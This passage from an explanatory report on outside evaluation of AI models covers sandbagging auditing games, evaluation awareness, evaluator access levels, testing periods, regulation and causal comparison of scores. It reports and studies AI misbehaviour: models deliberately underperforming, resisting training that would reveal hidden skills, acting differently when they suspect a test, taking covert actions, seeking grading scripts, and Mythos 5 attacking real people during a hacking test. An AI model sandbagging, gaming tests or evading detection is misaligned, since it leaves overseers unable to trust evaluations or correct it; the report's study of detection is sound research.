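Methods that examine the model's internals did better. A probe trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements gave clearly raised readings on Cedar across many benchmarks. But it also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, which the red team had added to trigger such probes. On Oak, its readings were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

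In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a benchmark task and looked for a jump in the score. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many benchmarks, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew or try the method on hacking puzzles, the only task on which Oak was sandbagging. In the end, the team was right about two of the five models.

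Random guessing would beat that result half the time, so five models are too few to measure how accurate the methods are. The game is more useful as a record of how each method can fail. It was also artificial, because the red team had trained the models to underperform. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might reveal them in its written reasoning, or adapt to the evaluators' methods.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports consistent differences, across several model designs, in how a model's attention heads work together under honest and sandbagging conditions. Researchers in a controlled experiment know which condition is which, but the auditing game suggests that evaluators who don't know this will find such internal signals harder to interpret.

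### Does further training give an upper bound?

Training can fail to bring out a dangerous skill even when the model has it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) created models that withstood reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever successful behaviour a model produces, but quickly regained the hidden skill when trained on worked examples. If a well-funded laboratory cannot train a model to do something dangerous, others may therefore still succeed with a different method. The score after training is an upper bound only on what the method used can achieve.

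A higher score after training is also ambiguous, because training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one solved hacking puzzle, and its score on such puzzles rose by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so treating the whole training gain as sandbagging would have overstated how much ability the red team had hidden. On noughts and crosses, one example took most of the models close to a perfect score, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves in the example.

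*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden skill and an absent one can look identical before training, and that the usual measures of training progress do not cleanly separate them afterwards. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training doesn't settle the question either. Training on worked examples and reinforcement learning can each draw out an existing skill or create a new one, depending on the examples and on how far training lets the model move from its original behaviour.

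Anyone can train an open-weight model, so the difference between a hidden skill and a missing one matters mainly because bringing out a hidden skill may take much less data and computing power than teaching a new one. The difference matters more for a hosted model that users cannot train. They can't add a missing skill, but one of them might find a prompt that brings out a hidden one.

Control comparisons can help to separate the two. An evaluator can give the same training to a reference model known not to be sandbagging and subtract its gain:

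extra gain = (suspect after − suspect before) − (reference after − reference before).

In the auditing game, the reference model gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks from a single example, so a 12-point gain by a suspect model would have been weak evidence that it had been holding back. The reference model was also much smaller than Cedar or Oak, and a larger model may learn faster. Several reference models of different sizes would make a better control.

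Training a model on one task and testing it on another makes it less likely that the training taught the tested skill. One programming example is unlikely to teach much chemistry, so a large improvement in chemistry would suggest that the model already had the knowledge. Cedar improved widely in this way. But the reference model also gained 10 points in reasoning after a programming example. The method also does little to detect a model like Oak that hides only one skill.

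The best control would be an otherwise identical model that definitely lacks the skill. Few models have such a counterpart, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* came close to being one for hazardous biology. If a suspect model reached a high score within ten training steps while its filtered counterpart needed thousands, the suspect model almost certainly had most of the knowledge already.

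### How often do models notice a test?

To hold back on tests but not in real use, a model must be able to tell them apart. Anthropic reports that test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of behaviour-test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with access to the model's internals examined each transcript, and a judge scored how clearly the internal signals linked test awareness to what the model did.

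*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns against treating different measures of test awareness as interchangeable. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien's report cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Counting only disclosures would have suggested that awareness had fallen between the two models, although the rate of correct identification had risen.

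### Effects on behaviour tests and capability tests

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. The results can be badly distorted if the model suspects a test, because it may behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. *SayDo* (2026), a test of AI models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other episodes. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, because an obviously dangerous task might both look like a test and make the model more careful.

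Directly changing a model's awareness of being tested gives better evidence. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. An ordinary API customer could not have run this experiment because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

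Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. During a UK AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether improved training or test awareness explains the change.

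There is much less evidence that awareness lowers scores on capability tests. For that to happen, the model must notice the test, prefer a low score and manage to produce one. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models given prompts designed to heighten their awareness sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform, but then produced correct code. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 comes from behaviour tests, so it doesn't justify adjusting the model's mathematics or programming scores by any particular amount.

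A model's awareness that it is being tested may even raise its capability score. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes models that search for grading scripts during a test and reason about how they will be graded. A model that finds the script may pass a task it could not otherwise have solved.

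## What access do outside evaluators get, and what should they get?

To tell whether a model is unable to do a task, refusing or sandbagging, outside evaluators may need to see its full reasoning text or activations, or to train it further. The developer of a closed model decides whether they get any of this access, and for how long.

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three aspects: model access, model information and time. Model access is what evaluators can do with the model, from sending prompts to changing its internals. Model information covers the training data, the deployed configuration, the company's own test results and its safeguards. They combine these aspects into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

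| Level | Model access added | Information added | Time | Question it newly answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, written reasoning, a helpful-only version, copies from different stages of training, filters on or off | System prompt, tools, risky topics in the training data, how well the filters perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Can the model do the task once filters and refusals are out of the way? |
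| AL2 | Grey-box: token probabilities, filter scores, control of sampling, training on the evaluator's own data | Sampling settings, tool connections, methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Does training bring out an ability that prompting missed? How narrowly did a filter catch or miss a request? |
| AL3 | White-box: all activations and gradients, training towards any objective, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Does the model have skills or hidden behaviours that its outputs don't reveal? Do the company's records support its claims? |

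(Gradients are numbers that show how the output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly.)

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than an ordinary API customer gets. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the test results. They consider AL2 feasible today, partly because companies have already granted parts of it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government testers in the UK and US the scores their filters assign. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

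The access levels don't clearly distinguish how much time evaluators get. The paper describes AL1 evaluators as too rushed to rerun tests or design their own, but its table gives them the same 20-day minimum as AL2. So anyone who reports an access level should also state the number of days.

### Why one aspect cannot replace another

Documents from a company can't replace deeper model access when an evaluator is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. An evaluator can't try every possible trigger, and Charnock and colleagues point out that backdoors are very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training data.

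Deeper access is also of little use without time. An evaluator with a week and full access to the activations still has to build probes, check them on known cases and investigate false alarms. In UK AISI's auditing game, the blue team could train the models but ran out of time before training all of them. Evaluators also need time to read any extra documents they receive.

Deeper access can still save some time. With token probabilities, an evaluator can read off the chance of each answer to a multiple-choice question instead of estimating it from repeated runs. This removes the error from random token sampling, which extra runs can only reduce. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of 200 questions and a 50% chance on the other half, one ordinary run has a standard error of √((0.04 + 0.17)/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 0.04 comes from the choice of questions and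 the 0.17 from token sampling. Reading the probabilities removes the 0.17, which lowers the standard error to √(0.04/200), or 1.4 points. The saving is much smaller if the model reasons at length before answering, because the evaluator then has to sample many lines of reasoning. Token probabilities also don't speed up the design of a new agent test.

### How long evaluators actually get

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing compliance with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days for an evaluation as appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The Code came out after Sonnet 4 but two months before Sonnet 4.5.

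The times below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of publicly disclosed testing periods. It is a rough guide, because an AI model did much of the research and miclchen checked only some entries.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
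| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI (the US government's testing centre) | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biology tests) | 8 days |

GPT-5 comes closest to the Code's figure. METR first received a version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release, but it is unclear whether METR had access for that whole period. Companies often do not disclose the testing period, so the list may not be typical of the industry. The periods in it do not move steadily towards 20 days, and the shortest is one of the most recent.

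Limited testing time especially weakens a finding that a model lacks an ability. In three days, evaluators can run existing tests and try some obvious prompts, but they will miss many abilities that a month of work would reveal.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it decided it did not have enough time. It received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. According to the system card, Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Withholding an assessment was more useful to readers than a clean result from a rushed test would have been.

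### Filters, reasoning and the company's word

With access to an unfiltered model, evaluators can measure its accuracy on the questions that the filter blocks, which was not possible in tests of the public Fable 5. A helpful-only version lets them also measure accuracy on questions that the model was trained to refuse. Charnock and colleagues note that companies sometimes report dangerous-capability results only with safeguards switched on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

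The model's written reasoning helps explain a failure. It may show that the model misread a tool's output, ran short of tokens or decided not to help, each of which calls for a different follow-up test. Evaluators need the original text because a summary could leave out the sentence that explains the failure.

A company can also attest to something without showing the evidence. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement reveals almost no secrets, and it has some value because the company has usually done more testing than the evaluator and would be taking a risk by lying. But METR could not check the statement, which would also be true if OpenAI had never run a comparable test. Full internal reports, which belong to AL3, would show how thoroughly the company had tested.

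### The tested version may not be the released one

Evaluators who start weeks before a release usually work on a checkpoint of a model still in development. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Further training can add abilities or change how the model refuses requests, so results from a checkpoint may not hold for the weights that customers get.

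Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer testing periods can make this worse, because the model has more time to change. Evaluators can develop their tests on an early checkpoint and rerun them on the final weights, which takes far less time than starting again. If the company doesn't allow the rerun, the evaluators' report should at least name the checkpoint they tested.

Some outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview used an early checkpoint that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was much stronger.

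### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and instead gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. The company described a leap in the model's ability to find vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software) and develop exploits (working attacks on those weaknesses). Most researchers could not test either claim. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained about this and added that it was unclear how much humans had helped the model.

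The UK's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Mythos Preview, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But according to Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, the tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development.

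The direction of that result is convincing because it appears in tests by several organisations, including UK AISI. Its size is less certain because Epoch AI worked from published scores, some of which it had to read off charts. Some benchmarks allowed one attempt, while others took the best of eight or sixteen. Epoch AI also could not confirm how the security company XBOW had run its test. In one of the most striking results, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI had to leave this result out because UK AISI had not published the average progress needed for the index.

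Epoch AI could not reach a firm conclusion about finding vulnerabilities. It found no benchmark that still had room for higher scores, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If the organisations had spent 3.6 times as much on searching as before, an older model with the same success rate per dollar could have produced the May figure.

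Other evidence suggested a smaller gain. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws matter. The curl result is weak evidence about software in general, though, because it covers a single project that other AI tools had already searched.

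It would have helped to run a fairly simple experiment that gave Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget and compared what they found. AL1 access would have been enough. Anthropic's partners had the model, but the reports from them that Epoch AI cites are mostly testimonials. Palo Alto Networks, for example, reported doing a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's.

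### What the rules require

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand the access it needs to do so (Article 92), request documents from providers (Article 91), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said the Commission can also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

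The Commission's AI Office began by requesting documents, which does not involve testing a model. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), to more than thirty recipients according to the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). The unit that would test models has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so it could probably examine only a few in depth at a time.

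The Code of Practice calls on companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, AL1 is the minimum, and a one-week test falls short of it. They admit that the Code is open to interpretation. The Code recommends 20 days for "most" evaluations, so a company could argue that its case is an exception.

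AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum with no legal force of its own, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Under the standard, evaluators should get enough technical access to assess the characteristic being tested, and relevant information such as system prompts, internal results and known weaknesses. The Forum also recommends letting evaluators fine-tune a model if its users can. According to AEF-1, evaluators often need at least 20 business days for substantially new systems, the same figure as in the Code.

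The United States relies on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 the government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. A presidential order in June offered security agencies a 30-day review of new models but no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August the White House decided to keep its framework for vetting models secret, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

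On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the results. The text allows that these steps might later become law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

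The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The dated commitments also don't specify what access the auditor gets. A company could pass an audit of how it monitors its models without the auditor measuring what the models can do.

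### The case for and against deeper access

Deeper access reduces both false negatives and false positives. Evaluators who can train a model or remove its filters are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. With more time and background information, they are also less likely to mistake a lucky run or a faulty test for evidence of such an ability. Customers and governments then have a reason to believe the result other than trust in the company.

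Developers' main worry is security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation has ended. The report was published by the British defence think tank RUSI and is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project.

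Some of the risks come with even modest access. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used token probabilities to uncover details of a commercial model's architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of a model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry what they learn at one to another, even without meaning to.

The proposed safeguards mostly let evaluators use a model without taking a copy. Evaluators can work through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or visit the developer's offices. Developers can set accounts to expire automatically, limit each person to the access their task requires, and log everything that person does. Secure enclaves, sealed computing environments in which each side's data stays private, could allow deeper inspection, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that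 these are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

Safeguards also take up staff time, and four weeks of testing can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person at the company to reduce the work. These measures can't remove the commercial cost of waiting, which is greatest when a rival is about to release something similar.

Security is a much stronger argument against AL3 than against AL1. Giving existing testers four weeks instead of one exposes few additional secrets, so security is a poor reason for the short periods in the table. For a model with major new abilities, letting testers train it through the developer's servers also seems worth the risk, because prompting alone often misses what a model can do. Full white-box access needs trials on closed models first, and government testers with secure facilities are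 probably best placed to run them.

### When the tested company sets the terms

Even a skilled evaluator with good access may depend on the company whose model it tests. The company usually chooses who tests the model, when they start, which checkpoint they see and which internal results they can read. If it can choose among several evaluators, it can stop inviting the strict ones. Confidentiality agreements protect real secrets, but they can also let a company delay or prevent publication of an unwelcome result.

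Funding and ownership are the easiest ties to spot between evaluators and developers. METR says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. By contrast, miclchen notes that one of the teams testing GPT-5 before its release belonged to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. METR investigated after OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

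These ties don't show that any result was wrong, and people who have worked at a frontier laboratory often know best how to test its models. Firms from outside the field, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, have fewer such ties but may have less experience drawing out a new model's abilities. Publishing the terms of access would help with either kind of evaluator, because readers could see whether the company had a veto over the report and whether it had refused any of the evaluator's requests.

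Government evaluators don't depend on the company for business, but they may face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be independent. The EU can demand access without being invited, but its regulator still has to know what to look for. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

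## When can a difference in scores be attributed to a cause?

Better access gives evaluators more trustworthy scores, but it doesn't explain why one score is higher than another. To attribute a higher score to new training, evaluators have to work out what the score would have been without that training.

### The missing outcome

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment as the difference between two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it, for the same subject at the same time. For new weights w′ and old weights w, the effect is

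Y(w′, s, h, q) − Y(w, s, h, q).

In medicine, a patient either takes the pill or doesn't, and nobody can observe the alternative. With AI models, anyone who has both sets of weights can run them on the same questions in the same setup and observe both outcomes, apart from random variation between runs.

Often one of the two results needed for the comparison is missing. The provider may have withdrawn the old model or changed the serving configuration along with the weights. Testing the effect of different training may require weights that never existed. In tests with people, a programmer who has fixed a bug with AI can't fix the same bug afresh without it.

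Researchers then need a substitute for the missing outcome, such as an older score, a different model or another programmer. The substitute is misleading if it differs in some other way that affects the result. This is usually due to confounding, where something influences both which treatment a case gets and its outcome.

Suppose programmers send most of their hard bugs to an expensive model and most of their easy ones to a cheap model. The expensive model fixes 50% of hard bugs and 90% of easy ones, and the cheap model fixes 40% and 80%. If the expensive model gets 80 hard bugs and 20 easy ones, it fixes 58 of the 100. If the cheap model gets 20 hard bugs and 80 easy ones, it fixes 72. The cheap model's overall score is 14 points higher, even though it scores 10 points lower on each kind of bug.

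If difficulty influenced which model got each bug, anyone who knows which bugs were hard can correct for this by comparing the models on bugs of similar difficulty. If nobody recorded the difficulty, nobody can detect the error from the records alone. Assigning each bug by coin toss avoids the problem, because difficulty then has no influence on the assignment and the two groups of bugs differ only by chance.

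### When one name covers several treatments

The formula for the effect also assumes that w′, w, s and h each refer to one definite thing. The statistician Donald Rubin made this part of a standard condition for causal claims, under which a treatment must not have hidden versions with different effects. Epidemiologists often illustrate the problem with body weight. The question "What would happen to this person's health if they weighed less?" has no single answer, because exercise, surgery and smoking can all reduce weight but affect health very differently.

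The same problem arises when a model name covers several serving configurations. Suppose a provider sends 90% of requests to servers where a model scores 70% and the other 10% to faulty servers where it scores 40%. The average is 67%, 2 points ahead of a rival that scores 65%. If half the requests later go to the faulty servers, the average drops to 55% and the rival leads by 10 points, though neither company has changed its model's weights.

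VanderWeele and Hernán showed in *Causal Inference under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2013) that a comparison can still have a causal meaning when a treatment comes in several versions. It estimates the effect of receiving a version drawn at random from the mix that people in the study received. The estimate applies elsewhere only if the mix is similar or the versions work equally well. A 2-point lead measured in March may therefore be a real effect of choosing one service over the other that month, but a poor guide to choosing in May if the versions being served have changed.

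### Five designs

| Design | What it estimates | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Change one part of the test setup and keep the model | The effect of that part on this model's score | The part contains several changes; the provider alters the system midway |
| Compare two snapshots through an API | The effect of switching from one service to the other | Other changes between the two tests |
| Compare many models with different training | How scores vary with some feature of training | The models also differ in other ways |
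| Train matched models that differ in one respect | The effect of that difference under one training recipe | Chance differences between training runs; poor transfer to other models |
| Randomise people to work with or without a model | The effect of offering the tool on their work | Refusals, dropouts and changing tools |

Changing the test setup is the easiest of these and can be informative, as in Anthropic's infrastructure experiment, which varied only the memory and processing limits. With a hosted model, the order of the runs matters. If an evaluator runs the old scaffold on Monday and the new one on Friday, a server fault on Friday will look like an effect of the scaffold. Alternating the two scaffolds or shuffling the order of the runs spreads such faults over both.

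A new scaffold may differ from the old one in its tools, instructions and time limit. Comparing scores under the two scaffolds then shows the effect of switching, but not which feature was responsible. To find that out, an evaluator has to vary the features separately and in combination. Even then, the effect of one feature may depend on another. Suppose a model scores 60% with neither a search tool nor extra time, 62% with the search tool, 63% with the extra time, and 70% with both. The search tool adds 2 points under the short time limit and 7 under the long one, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the 10-point gain is due to the search tool.

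### Two snapshots and a reference model

If the old and new snapshots are both still available, the evaluator can run them on the same day in shuffled order, with the same questions and test setup. The serving configuration may still differ, because the provider may use different filters or system prompts for the two snapshots. The comparison therefore measures the effect of switching from one service to the other, which is what a customer needs to know, but it doesn't show that the new weights are better.

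Providers eventually withdraw old snapshots, and evaluators can then compare a new snapshot only with the old one's recorded score. In the following invented example, an evaluator updated the scaffold between testing the old snapshot and testing the new one. On both dates, the evaluator also tested a downloaded open-weight model, whose weights had not changed, as a reference.

| Invented scores | March | September | Change |
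|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model (old snapshot, then new) | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Reference model (same weights) | 50% | 53% | +3 |

The reference model's weights didn't change, so something else, probably the scaffold, raised its score by 3 points. Subtracting this from the hosted model's gain gives an adjusted estimate of 5 − 3 = 2 points. This is the same calculation as the control comparison for sandbagging, and economists call it difference-in-differences.

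This comparison assumes that the old snapshot would also have gained exactly 3 points if the provider had kept it. Nobody can check this directly, because the old snapshot's later score is missing. The assumption would be more believable if the evaluator had tested both models regularly before March and their scores had moved together.

It could fail because the new scaffold may suit the hosted model better than the reference model. It could also fail because the reference model runs on the evaluator's own computers, so changes in the provider's software don't affect its score. The 2 points would then include any gain from a bug the provider fixed in July. The score of an old snapshot of another model on the same API might reflect the bug fix, but the evaluator would have to trust the provider not to have changed the snapshot's weights.

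The reference model should also start from a score similar to the old snapshot's, because otherwise the estimated effect can depend heavily on whether the evaluator assumes equal gains in points or equal proportional gains in odds (successes divided by failures). Suppose the reference model had risen from 90% to 93%, which multiplies its odds by about 1.48. An equal gain in points would take the old snapshot from 60% to 63%, while an equal proportional gain in odds would take it to 68.9%. The new snapshot scored 65%, so the estimated effect would be +2.0 points under the first assumption and −3.9 points under the second. With the original reference model, which rose from 50% to 53%, the estimates are +2.0 and +2.2 points.

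The adjustment also adds noise because it uses four scores instead of two. If run-to-run variation gives each score a standard error of 1 point, the raw gain of 5 points has a margin of about ±2.8 and is clearly above zero. The adjusted gain of 2 points has a margin of ±3.9, so the evaluator could not rule out that the new snapshot is no better than the old one.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, apply the same method to companies. They use records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They test whether work changed more at firms that adopted the tools than it did elsewhere over the same period. Coding productivity rose, but the gains only partly carried through to software output, and employment did not change to match. With AI agents, one reason output gained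 less was a bottleneck in code review, which took longer and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

The firms chose when to adopt AI tools, so the assumption needs checking here too. If firms tend to buy these tools just as they start an ambitious project, some of the extra coding would have happened anyway.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Comparing models from different developers is harder because the models differ in size, data, training methods and much else. Researchers can adjust for known differences, but an unmeasured one can still look like progress, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

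Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked at how much models had been trained on the kind of task in a benchmark, which they call "training on the test task". This differs from contamination because the training data need not contain any of the test's own questions. A developer might include question-and-answer exercises in a model's early training, or choose the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers regard these practices as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

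They tested 56 open base models, meaning models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The two benchmarks were the general-knowledge test MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The researchers then fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and 0 for older models. The number of interest is θ, the newer models' average lead over older models pretrained with the same computing power.

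Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested them again. The lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models had improved far more than newer ones, and many of them had scored no better than guessing before the training.

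So the apparent progress in scores at a given amount of computing power largely disappeared. Models could still improve, because developers were also using more computing power, which the formula holds constant, and scores still rose with it after the preparation. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result can't be applied directly to the gains of the past two years.

One could object that the older models may have learned mathematics the newer ones already knew when they were prepared on 600,000 mathematics problems. If so, the newer models' earlier lead reflected a real difference in mathematical ability.

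The researchers answer this objection well for multiple-choice tests. They tested models on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by comparing how probable the model finds each possible answer. Scored that way, newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they do on MMLU. The questions were the same, so the lead probably came from handling the multiple-choice format better. This argument doesn't apply to GSM8K, where the objection is stronger.

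*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses a preparation from which models learn much less. It has two stages, both using reinforcement learning.

1. The model practises on one problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It answers each question several times, and training rewards whichever answer is most common.

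A model that practises on test questions may score higher just because it has seen them, so Wang and Heckel split a benchmark in half and prepared the models on one half only. The models scored almost the same on both halves, which suggests that they had not just adapted to particular questions.

Researchers applied the method to the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that various groups had trained further to reason about mathematics. In published results, these versions scored 27 points higher on average than the original. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost vanished, and the original beat several of the other versions. Some of the 27-point gap may be due to differences in testing, since the published scores come from different papers.

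One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. Its developer had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can give a model reasoning ability that the preparation cannot. The exception also shows that the preparation does not push every model to the same score.

The training method can affect how much a model's score depends on the choice of training data. When Wang and Heckel used ordinary training on 1,000 worked examples, a small model's score on one mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four collections the examples came from. With their own method, which starts from a single problem, changing that problem moved the score by less than 1 point.

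Giving models equal preparation before a test suits a comparison of what they can do, because it removes disadvantages that a little practice would overcome. A comparison of delivered performance should omit this step, because a customer who uses a model as supplied gets its performance without the extra preparation, and benefits if the developer's training made it good at the customer's kind of task.

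### Creating the difference on purpose

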